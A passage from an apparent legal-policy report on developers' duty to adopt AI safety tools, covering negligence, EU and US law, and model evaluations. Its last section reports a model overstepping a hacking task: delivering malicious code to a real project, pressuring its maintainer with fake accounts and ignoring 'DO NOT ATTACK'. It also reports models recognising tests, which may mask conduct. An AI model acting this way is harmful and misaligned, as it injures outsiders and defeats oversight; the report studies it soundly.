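The same would happen at the pharmacy chain from the earlier example. If the chain switches on its monitor, somebody has to update it, read its alerts and decide which orders to release. A pharmacist who releases a dangerous order after a correct alert has made a mistake that wasn't possible before. The cost side of the Hand formula should include this work, which may well cost more than the software.

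Firms that avoid new tools to escape the duties that come with them can still be liable, because after the T. J. Hooper case a court can find a firm negligent for not having a useful device. Under the law of war, by contrast, a state that refuses to buy guidance kits never acquires a duty to use them. Adopting a device early also carries some risk of liability, as Greenberg notes of doctors in *Medical Malpractice and New Devices*. A firm therefore has little to gain legally by going without a tool that is already cheap and proven, but waiting may be legally safer when the tool is experimental.

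### Designs that nobody has sold

American courts face a related question when they decide whether a product's design is defective. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Many states use some version of this test, while others judge a design by what an ordinary consumer would expect. Courts applying the restatement's test consider the alternative's cost, its effect on how well the product works and any new dangers it creates, so the test resembles the Hand formula.

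A buyer injured by a vaporiser that overheated when it ran dry could show that rival manufacturers already fitted an automatic cut-off that would have prevented this. But under the Restatement, the alternative design doesn't have to be on sale anywhere. The buyer can rely on an expert who explains convincingly that the manufacturer could have built it at the time, and normally doesn't need a working prototype.

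Of these bodies of law, product liability therefore comes closest to imposing a duty to develop. The pram maker from the first section might be liable for not designing a hinge guard, even though none existed, if an engineer could show that one was practical with the materials and knowledge of the day. This would be much harder to show for a method that needed a scientific breakthrough. For example, an expert would struggle to testify that a company could have built a reliable tool for reading an AI model's thoughts when researchers still disagreed about how to begin.

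It's also uncertain how much of this applies to AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts have mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical object, though there are few cases. A monitor might then count as part of a delivery robot's design but not a chatbot's. Someone injured by a chatbot could still sue its developer for negligence and cite the lack of a monitor.

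### How scholars apply this to AI

Legal scholars disagree more about whether anyone can apply the formula to AI than about the formula itself. Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly because it accounts for the benefits a risky activity brings to other people. A strictly liable developer pays for all the harm its model causes but can't charge for all the benefits, so it may hold back a model that would do far more good than harm. Negligence avoids this by making the developer liable only if it left out a reasonable precaution.

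The disadvantage is that the injured person has to identify the precaution. That was easy in the pharmacy case, because the software had a monitor with an off switch. It would be very hard if an AI agent had emptied someone's bank account and the victim knew nothing about how the developer trained or tested the agent. Ramakrishnan therefore wants courts to adopt a malfunction doctrine, similar to one in product liability. If a model's behavior closely resembles a crime or a deliberate wrong, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety, the case could go to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong.

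At present, the injured person has to show that a better evaluation or monitor was available. Under Ramakrishnan's proposal, a developer hoping to persuade the jury would have a strong reason to explain which tools it used and why it rejected others. No court has to accept the proposal, and it would bring negligence closer to strict liability, which Ramakrishnan otherwise resists.

*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) also favours negligence, because it directs attention to the people who build AI systems, but doubts that "reasonable" has a settled meaning in this field. Long-running efforts to define reasonable software development have not succeeded. The profession is split into factions, and there is little evidence that any one approach is safer. A standard might be easier to settle for AI, since most commercial developers use similar methods and the community is fairly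 small. But in its AI Risk Management Framework, the best-known American guidance, the National Institute of Standards and Technology notes a lack of consensus on how to measure the relevant risks.

Choi suggests that courts might judge AI developers by customary care, as they traditionally judge doctors. A developer who followed a recognised school of thought would be safe from liability, even if other experts strongly disagreed with it. Lawsuits would still be useful, because experts would have to tell the court what the industry's customs are, and nobody could defend an obviously unacceptable practice.

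Deferring to custom would largely remove Hand's rule from AI. If every leading developer skipped a certain evaluation, skipping it would be the custom, and a judge could not find that the whole industry had lagged. Deference makes sense for doctors because their customs have built up over long experience with patients. AI developers have had only a few years, and they compete to release models quickly, so their customs deserve less trust. But the Helling case shows how easily judges can overestimate a test. The best compromise for AI also seems to be the Washington court's later position, which treats custom as evidence but lets an expert persuade the court that it isn't good enough.

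Even under the ordinary standard, Choi would not expect a reasonable developer to use cutting-edge research, especially if it is not yet well established in practice. This is consistent with the T. J. Hooper case, where radios were already common. Choi's view would protect a developer that had not adopted an interpretability method from last month's papers, but not one that ignored a technique most of its competitors used.

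Several bodies are drafting written standards for AI, which might reduce the uncertainty about custom. Some companies hope these standards will work as safe harbours, meaning that a firm that followed them could not be liable. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) examines how American courts have used standards in reported cases about other technologies, from railways to medical devices. Courts mostly treated standards as evidence. Complying with a standard was almost never conclusive, and failing to comply was rarely enough to lose a case. Courts considered what a party was trying to prove, whether the standard covered the defendant and the risk, whether it reflected what people knew at the time, and whether a reliable expert could explain it.

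Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to be even more cautious with AI standards, because these are appearing unusually early, before engineers have settled on methods or learned much from accidents. An expert might still use an AI standard to show that a precaution was feasible. If a published standard describes how to log everything an AI agent does, a developer can't easily claim that logging is impossible. The survey is fairly small, as its authors acknowledge, but its result fits well with Hand's rule, since a court that won't let an industry's customs set the legal test is unlikely to change its mind because the industry has written them down. Some legislatures have given standards more force than this.

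### Reasonable care and feasible precautions

Under both negligence law and the law of war, people are expected to weigh the benefit of a precaution against its burden on them, given what they knew at the time. The two bodies of law differ on several points that matter for AI tools.

The first difference is money. A firm may leave out a precaution because it costs more than the harm it would prevent, but Schmitt finds no basis for counting a weapon's price when a commander decides what is feasible. Commanders may still consider scarcity, delay and other uses of the same equipment, which narrows the difference. But a pharmacy chain can openly argue that its monitor was too expensive, while on Schmitt's view a commander would struggle to justify dropping an unguided bomb for that reason.

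They also differ on whether someone must acquire safer equipment. The tug owner had to supply working radios, but none of the lawyers discussed earlier could point to a settled rule that requires an army to buy guided bombs. This is partly because Article 57 binds the people who plan attacks, while negligence law applies to the company as a whole, which can't blame its purchasing department. A company can also usually avoid the activity. If the tug owner couldn't afford radios, it could keep its tugs in port. A country under attack can't sensibly postpone its defence until it can afford better weapons.

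Negligence law sets a minimum standard for everyone who takes up an activity, whereas the precautions an army owes in war depend on its means. Choi explains that a teenager who has just passed a driving test must drive as carefully as a professional racing driver, and that an unpaid hobbyist who builds an AI model would have to know what any reasonable modeller knows. Lack of money or experience doesn't usually lower the standard, though Utter notes that special knowledge can raise it.

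The law may still require less of a small firm if it creates less risk. Suppose a monitoring service charges every pharmacy business $10,000 a year. The service might prevent $500,000 of expected harm at a national chain that handles millions of orders, but only $2,000 at a village pharmacy. The village pharmacy can reasonably go without it because it has few customers to endanger, though a lack of money alone would not be a good enough reason. If the vendor charged a few cents per order instead, the village pharmacy would probably have to buy the service too.

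The law-of-war rule that armies need not acquire precise weapons does not carry over to AI companies and oversight tools, because it rests on the position of commanders and on states' freedom to set their own defence budgets. Neither has an equivalent in a software company. The debate about armies is more useful for questions about tools that someone already has. It shows, for example, why a tool may be reasonable to use in one place and not in another, and why anyone who relies on a tool has to know how often it is wrong.

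Precautions in war also place a different kind of burden on different people. They may endanger soldiers or let the enemy escape. When a firm adds a monitor, the burden is mostly money, delay and lost convenience, which courts can usually compare with injuries more easily. But if the monitor delays medicine that a patient urgently needs, the court has to compare one risk of injury with another.

### Five questions

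Judges don't use a single checklist for new devices, but the cases return to the same few matters. In *Gates v. Jensen* the patient's proposed instruction told the jury to consider the cost of the tests, how easy they were to perform, the risk to the patient and how reliable they were. The court thought she was entitled to it. With the lessons of the other cases added, five questions cover most of the ground:

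- **Does it work?** The radio brought in forecasts that three captains had acted on. The eye test was less reliable than the Helling court assumed. What counts is the evidence available before the accident.
- **Can this firm get it?** The tug owner could buy a suitable radio. A method that exists only in a research paper, or only inside a competitor, may be out of reach.
- **How much harm does it prevent beyond existing measures?** This is the marginal version of the Hand formula, and it is why a second monitor may be worth much less than the first.
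- **What does it cost?** The cost includes staff time, delays and the work caused by false alarms as well as the price.
- **Does it add new risks?** A device may be dangerous in itself, or people may come to rely on it too much and drop other checks.

The answers affect one another. A tool that works only moderately well may still be obligatory if it is nearly free, and an excellent one may be optional if the firm's other measures already catch almost everything. Industry custom is evidence on several of the questions. If many firms use a tool, it probably works, and other firms can probably get it and afford it. If no firm uses it, that is some evidence of the opposite, unless the whole industry has the same reason to ignore the problem.

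The duty determines which questions are hardest. When a firm already has the tool, as the pharmacy chain did, its availability is clear, and the parties argue about the other four questions. Availability and price matter much more for a duty to acquire a tool. For a duty to develop one, an injured person has to answer all five questions about something nobody has built, so such claims seldom look promising outside product design.

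The pharmacy chain would lose on most of these questions if people had known at the time what the later tests showed. Its argument that pharmacists already checked a sample of orders is weak, because a sample of one in twenty, say, would have caught few of the dangerous ones. Its argument about false alarms depends on how many harmless orders the monitor stopped and how long a pharmacist took to release them. The chain could have measured both by running the monitor for a week.

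## Laws and codes that tie the duty to the state of the art

A statute that names a particular safety tool may be out of date within a year or two. Many legislatures avoid this by referring to what is technically possible, what experts regard as best, or the latest edition of a published standard, so that the duty rises as these advance without any change to the statute's wording.

Suppose researchers publish a test in March that reveals dangerous abilities older tests miss. It costs $200,000 per model, and by September two of the six leading developers use it. Whether the other four have to use it depends on the wording that binds them:

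- If they must do what is "technically feasible", they probably have to, since two competitors have shown that it can be done. Cost matters only if the law also asks for some balance.
- If they must follow the "state of the art", it depends on whether the law means the best that anyone does or what most experts accept.
- If they owe "reasonable care", the test has to prevent more than $200,000 of expected harm beyond what their other tests prevent.
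- If they only have to publish a safety plan and follow it, they need the test only if their plan promises it.

"State of the art" is the hardest of these to pin down. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court distinguished three meanings in 1978, in a case about a fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar. The mildest, which is close to custom, requires a firm to follow the rules that most practitioners accept. The next requires it to keep up with the latest technical developments, even if most practitioners haven't. The strictest, which German law applied to nuclear plants, also requires the precautions that scientists consider necessary. The authorities cannot license a plant without them, even if engineers can't yet build them.

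### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 uses several of these wordings. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, explain that the Act defines high-risk systems mainly by their use and general-purpose models with systemic risk by their capabilities. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk because employers use it in hiring. The model it runs on may also pose a systemic risk, however it is used, and the Act presumes that it has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

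Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks for as long as the system is in use and to keep reviewing how they do it. They must eliminate or reduce the risks they identify "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. This doesn't require every feasible improvement, because the same article calls for an appropriate balance between measures and accepts some remaining risk. Article 8 also refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which is close to the least demanding German level. A provider probably doesn't have to adopt a method published last month, but it can't rely on the tools it had at launch once experts have accepted better ones.

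For general-purpose models with systemic risk, Article 55 requires evaluations using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". These include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The requirements to be standardised and state of the art can conflict, because a protocol becomes standard after many people have used it, and by then researchers may have found something better. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists three further duties for developers of these models: assessing and mitigating risks, reporting incidents, and ensuring cybersecurity. It describes all four duties as broadly worded.

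Signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but a developer that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, and one that doesn't must show this some other way. The Code's safety and security chapter calls for model evaluations that are at least state of the art, which its glossary defines as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. A signatory therefore can't defend a weak evaluation by saying that its competitors do the same. Hand reached a similar result for tugboats, but his standard was less strict because it required only precautions worth their cost.

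The Code also requires developers to use outside evaluators. According to CSIS, a developer is exempt if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if the developer can't find suitable experts. As more people learn to evaluate models, fewer developers will qualify for the second exemption, even if the Code itself doesn't change. Companies complained that this requirement went further than the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

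The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their providers a year later. The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. As of December 2026, Article 55 binds the developers of the largest models, but a firm selling recruitment software has another year before Article 9 applies to it.

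### Defects that nobody could have found

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, which American courts have mostly declined to do. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

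The old 1985 directive had a similar defence, which the EU's Court of Justice interpreted in 1997. The court held that the relevant knowledge is the most advanced that exists, regardless of what the industry usually does or what the manufacturer knew, but that it must be accessible. The court's adviser gave an example of inaccessible knowledge: a researcher in Manchuria publishes only in a local Chinese-language journal, which a European manufacturer could hardly have read.

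Suppose a company releases an app in January 2027 that suggests insulin doses. Its model misreads an unusual decimal format, and no method known at the time could have revealed the flaw. If a patient is injured that spring, the company has a defence. In March 2028 a university publishes an interpretability method that finds the flaw in an afternoon. From then on the company has no defence for any new version that still contains the flaw, even if nobody at the company has read the paper.

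It may lose the defence for the old version too. Under the Directive, the defence also depends on what people could discover while the product was still within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can send out updates still has control. It's less clear whether the company could use the defence against a patient injured in February 2028, a month before the method appeared. Holding the company responsible for something nobody could yet find would largely defeat the purpose of the defence, but the courts have not had to decide this.

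Under the Directive, the cost of finding a flaw doesn't affect whether it counts as discoverable. If the university's method cost €5 million to run and the flaw was likely to cause €1 million of harm, a careful company could skip the method under the Hand formula. Under the Directive, it would still have to compensate the patients because the flaw was discoverable. The Directive makes the company pay for harm from flaws the method would have revealed, without requiring it to acquire the method, so the company has a financial reason to use the method once it costs less than the harm.

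An English case suggests that the defence may be narrower still. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. For part of the period, no screening test could identify which bags carried the virus, but the High Court rejected the defence because the blood authorities knew that some bags were infected. On this reading, the defence covers only kinds of defect that nobody knew about. Developers know that language models sometimes invent facts, so they could hardly call an invented dose undiscoverable just because they couldn't predict which answers would be wrong.

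Courts in the EU don't have to follow that ruling, and it is harsh on a supplier that can do nothing about a known risk except stop supplying. If they do follow it, better tools will shrink the defence. A tool that finds one flaw removes the defence for that flaw, and a tool that reveals a new kind of flaw could remove it for every later example, including the ones the tool misses.

### American states: reasonable care or a published plan

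American bills requiring reasonable care have done worse than bills requiring a published plan. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required the developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. According to CSIS, it would also have required a way to shut a model down completely and placed duties on the operators of computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that a law covering only the most expensive models might give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that later bills in California, New York and Michigan dropped liability for developers, one of the most controversial parts of SB 1047.

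Colorado enacted its AI Act in 2024. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that the Act covered the development and use of high-risk systems, while California's later law deals mainly with the largest models. As passed, the Colorado Act required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination by those systems. It gave a defence to firms that found and fixed a violation, provided they also followed the latest version of the risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or an equivalent. Because the defence referred to the latest version, the requirement would have risen each time NIST revised the framework. However, the legislature postponed the start date, so the 2024 text is more useful as an example of drafting than as a guide to what firms in Colorado owe today.

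California's second attempt, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. An analysis by the California State Assembly calls it much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the text, shows what large developers have to do:

- They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
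- They must review the framework at least once a year, and if they change it materially they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.
- Before or when they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.
- They may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow the framework, although statements that were reasonable and in good faith are exempt.

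The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" incorporating "industry-consensus best practices". This looks like a reference to the state of the art, but the word "approaches" weakens it a good deal. A developer that wrote "we consider new evaluation methods case by case" would arguably have described its approach. The developer in the example at the start of this section could learn about the $200,000 test, decide against it and say nothing, as long as it never promised in its framework to use the test.

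New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. The Carnegie Endowment reports that this version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. The governor signed the act that December, and the final text, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is much closer to California's SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53 normally allows 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring outside evaluation. CSIS reports that earlier versions of both SB 53 and RAISE included the same requirement, and that the legislatures removed it.

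A law's scope can go out of date as well as its duties. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heavier duties fall only on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that any such threshold will eventually cover ordinary models from small firms, and that many thresholds missed the first reasoning models, which owed much of their ability to training done after the main run. SB 53 addresses part of this problem by counting the later training too. From January 2027, a state department must also recommend updates to the definitions every year, but its recommendations don't change the law. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can designate a smaller model directly.

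### Holding firms to their own plans

Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, described SB 53 as requiring a firm to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. He was commenting on the first public dispute under the law, which Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misalignment at that level, and that the company had released the model without them.

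OpenAI denied this. It said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently over long periods, that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had clarified the point in the model's safety report. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure that kind of independence, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

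The dispute was about what OpenAI had promised. Nobody could use the framework to argue that a careful developer would have added the safeguards anyway. The law also gives developers a reason to promise little, and vaguely, because they might break any precise commitment they make. A firm that follows an ambitious plan nine times out of ten is in more legal trouble than one that always follows a modest plan.

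*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative think tank AEI, defends mandatory transparency laws as the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is a good argument against a statute that lists particular tests, but a weaker one against a duty of reasonable care, which lists none and can change as quickly as the evidence does. The better objection to reasonable care is probably that firms can't tell in advance what it requires.

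Publication may still raise the standard of care indirectly. If six developers publish their plans and the plans show that four of them run a certain evaluation, a patient's lawyer can use this as evidence that the other two could have run it. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in this way, though Hurwitz and Lu's survey suggests that courts would treat them only as evidence.

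A published promise can also expose a developer to claims under older laws. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance statutes in its heading and alleges, among other things, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. By the time of the suit, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

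### When competitors have weaker safeguards

Some company frameworks let the company relax its safeguards if other developers lack them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also committed to keeping its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

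Such a clause has some merit. Suppose a filter stops 100 people a year from getting help with a cyberattack. If a rival releases an equally capable model with no filter, and 90 of those people switch to it, the first company's filter now prevents only ten attacks. Under the marginal version of the Hand formula, the filter has lost most of its value, but a company that kept it would still bear the full burden of lost customers and refused requests.

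But this reasoning works only for misuse by people who can easily switch to a rival's system. It doesn't apply to harm that a company's own agents do by accident, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make those accidents less likely or serious. It also fails if the ten remaining attacks are bad enough to justify the filter by themselves. And if every developer has such a clause, the first one to drop a safeguard may release all the others from theirs. Under negligence law, by contrast, a court can find that the entire industry was careless.

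SB 53 would do little to prevent this. A developer could change its framework and publish its reasons within 30 days, and if the framework already contained the clause, it might not have to change anything. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, has found signs that developers are moving in this direction. According to KQED, it found that four leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had weakened or dropped earlier promises to stop development if they came close to certain red lines.

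### A bank that failed to monitor

Australia's anti-money-laundering law also requires firms to write their own plans, but it requires those plans to be adequate. Banks must adopt a programme for detecting financial crime, monitor their customers' transactions, and have systems suited to the risks they face. In 2020 the bank Westpac agreed to pay A$1.3 billion for more than 23 million breaches, and the Federal Court approved the penalty.

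Most of the breaches were late reports of international transfers, but the relevant ones here concerned monitoring. Frequent small payments to the Philippines and other parts of South-East Asia can be a sign that the sender is paying for child abuse. According to AUSTRAC, the regulator, Westpac had known about this pattern since at least 2013 from official guidance and its own risk assessments. Yet the bank did not set up a suitable automated check on one of its low-cost payment services until 2018, and other channels went without one for longer.

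Inadequate monitoring was itself a breach, so AUSTRAC didn't have to prove that a better check would have saved a particular child. That kind of causation can be very difficult to prove in negligence. Westpac already ran automated monitoring and needed to add a rule for a pattern it knew about, so the duty it breached was closer to a duty to use a tool than to a duty to acquire or develop one.

The case is a limited precedent. Westpac settled, so the judge didn't have to decide how good a monitoring system must be when the bank and the regulator disagree. The regulator had also described the pattern in advance, and nobody has described AI agents' misbehavior as clearly.

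*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *ASIC v RI Advice* (2022), in which the Federal Court of Australia held that a financial firm had broken its licence duties by managing a known cyber risk inadequately. The judge accepted that no firm can reduce that risk to zero, and relied on experts in the field rather than public expectations to decide what was adequate. Washington's courts came to much the same view about doctors.

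A similar law for AI would require developers to monitor their agents adequately and let a regulator penalise failures to do so before anyone was hurt. The standard would rise as tools improve, because what experts consider adequate would change. The regulator would need enough expertise to tell a weak monitor from a strong one.

### Federal plans to override the states

The state laws may not last. President Trump's administration wants a single, lighter national law, and a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. CSIS also describes a June 2026 order that created a voluntary scheme for giving the government access to models before release. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so whether the state laws survive depends largely on Congress.

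House proposals have become more demanding over the year. In June, a draft bill would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, two of the House members working on the issue introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would add independent audits and incident reports under uniform national standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors from both parties.

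By September, Senate negotiators were considering a stronger bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the draft would create a duty of care requiring developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models, and companies could challenge its decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators hadn't published a text, so it wasn't clear whether "duty of care" meant a standard that courts could apply to new tools or another duty to write a plan.

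The most important question for the standard of care is whether any of these bills would also displace ordinary negligence claims. A ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models" arguably wouldn't, because negligence law applies to everyone. A bill that did displace those claims, and required only a published plan, would leave injured people with no way to argue that a developer should have used a better tool.

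### Certificates in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Ball instead proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and certified firms would be protected from tort claims over users' misuse of their models. Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and he wants the private bodies to compete over cost, technical standards and methods of checking firms. They would assess the whole firm and its practices, which would avoid having to define which models to cover.

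The protection and the certainty would both be valuable. A developer would know before releasing a model whether it had taken enough care, whereas under negligence law it might wait ten years for a court to decide. The certifiers could also require a new monitoring method within weeks of its publication.

They might not want to, though. Developers would choose and presumably pay their certifier, so they would have reason to prefer a lenient one. Ball anticipates a race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it, but the government would need to understand the technology well enough to notice when a certifier had become too lenient. Governments often turn to private bodies partly because they lack that expertise.

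Victims would lose from the bargain. Suppose a certifier approves a developer in January, a cheap and effective fraud monitor comes on the market in April, and in June a swindler uses the developer's model to empty a pensioner's savings account. Under negligence law, the pensioner could argue that the developer should have adopted the monitor. Under Ball's proposal, the pensioner would have no claim against the developer, and the swindler has probably vanished. The protection covers only misuse by users, so it would not block claims over accidents caused by the developer's own agents.

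Kierans and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson about misuse from nuclear power. They argue that AI companies should answer for misuse of their systems, just as nuclear operators who fail to secure a plant remain liable for harm that other people cause. They don't oppose certification, and suggest using a cap on liability to attract firms, as the American nuclear industry has had since 1957. But they concede that a cap doesn't reduce the harm itself and can leave compensation far below the damage.

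A certificate could create a presumption that the firm was careful, rather than give it full immunity. An injured person could rebut that presumption by showing that a better tool had become available and was worth its cost. The certificate could also expire. Ohio gives companies a defence against some data-breach claims if they follow a recognised cybersecurity framework, but when the publisher revises the framework, they have one year to comply with the new version or lose the defence. A year is a long time in AI, so a deadline of a few months might suit a monitor that a firm can switch on in an afternoon.

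## Whether evaluations and interpretability have become obligatory

Reasonable care and the state of the art both depend on what the available tools can do, so a court applying either standard to an AI company would need evidence about particular tools, and a good deal of it now exists. Evaluations find some dangers well enough that the developer of a leading model would struggle to justify running none. Interpretability has had some successes, but ordinary prompting or retraining worked better in several experiments, and it is much harder to argue that the law requires developers to use interpretability.

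### Testing what a model can do

In a dangerous-capability test, testers give a model a harmful task in a controlled setting and record how far it gets. For hacking, they often use a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model has to break into one step at a time, so they can measure partial progress as well as success. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, built a range called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it.

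The institute can also switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. This shows what the model could do for someone who got past the filters, and so how good they need to be.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, and the institute began building harder ranges. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that it took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps.

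OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI rates one of its models "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days in November before its release. OpenAI launched the model with a Critical rating shortly afterwards, and the institute concluded that its results supported that rating.

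*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a different set of tests, from the security-testing firm Irregular's work with OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Two organisations using different tests both found a sharp increase, so it is probably real.

It's less clear what the increase means for a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The safeguards were also off, so the 12 successes don't show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a bank, but they do show that its developer needs strong safeguards, which is the main thing a developer has to find out before a release.

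### Testing how a model behaves

A behavioural test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. One of the most informative recent examples followed an accident in July 2026, when AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the challenge in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

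*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation with no access to the real internet to test whether this was a one-off. An automated system wrote 100 scenarios, each giving the tested model a hacking challenge with a specified target and a summary of its earlier failed attempts. Another AI model ran the simulation. The researchers recorded how far the tested model went towards attacking an outsider, from looking the outsider up to trying to deliver malicious code.

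| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The researchers also replayed the original incident after adding up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its own earlier work. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Once they had added about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when the researchers let it carry on with the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

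A developer who had only questioned Mythos 5 about right and wrong would have learned very little about this danger. A court therefore has to ask which evaluations the developer ran, not just whether it ran any, because an interview and a simulated job can produce opposite results for the same model.

### How far to trust the results

Capability tests quickly become outdated. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. Once a model succeeds in every run, the test can't distinguish it from a stronger model. A developer that kept testing its strongest models on The Last Ones would learn almost nothing from the results.

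At the median price, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs used about $2,000 of computing, which is trivial for a large developer. Building the range costs much more. If six specialists cost $20,000 a month each, five months of their work comes to $600,000. Spread over 20 models, that is $30,000 per model, but a range that the first strong model solves may be useful for only two or three, which would raise the cost to between $200,000 and $300,000 per model.

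A bigger problem with behavioural tests is that the model may recognise them. Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour rather than from recognising the test more often.

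Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the results of its commands as fabricated, so it may have attacked partly because it thought nothing was real. The attacks were still outside its instructions, but the 32% figure may overstate what it would do on the open internet.

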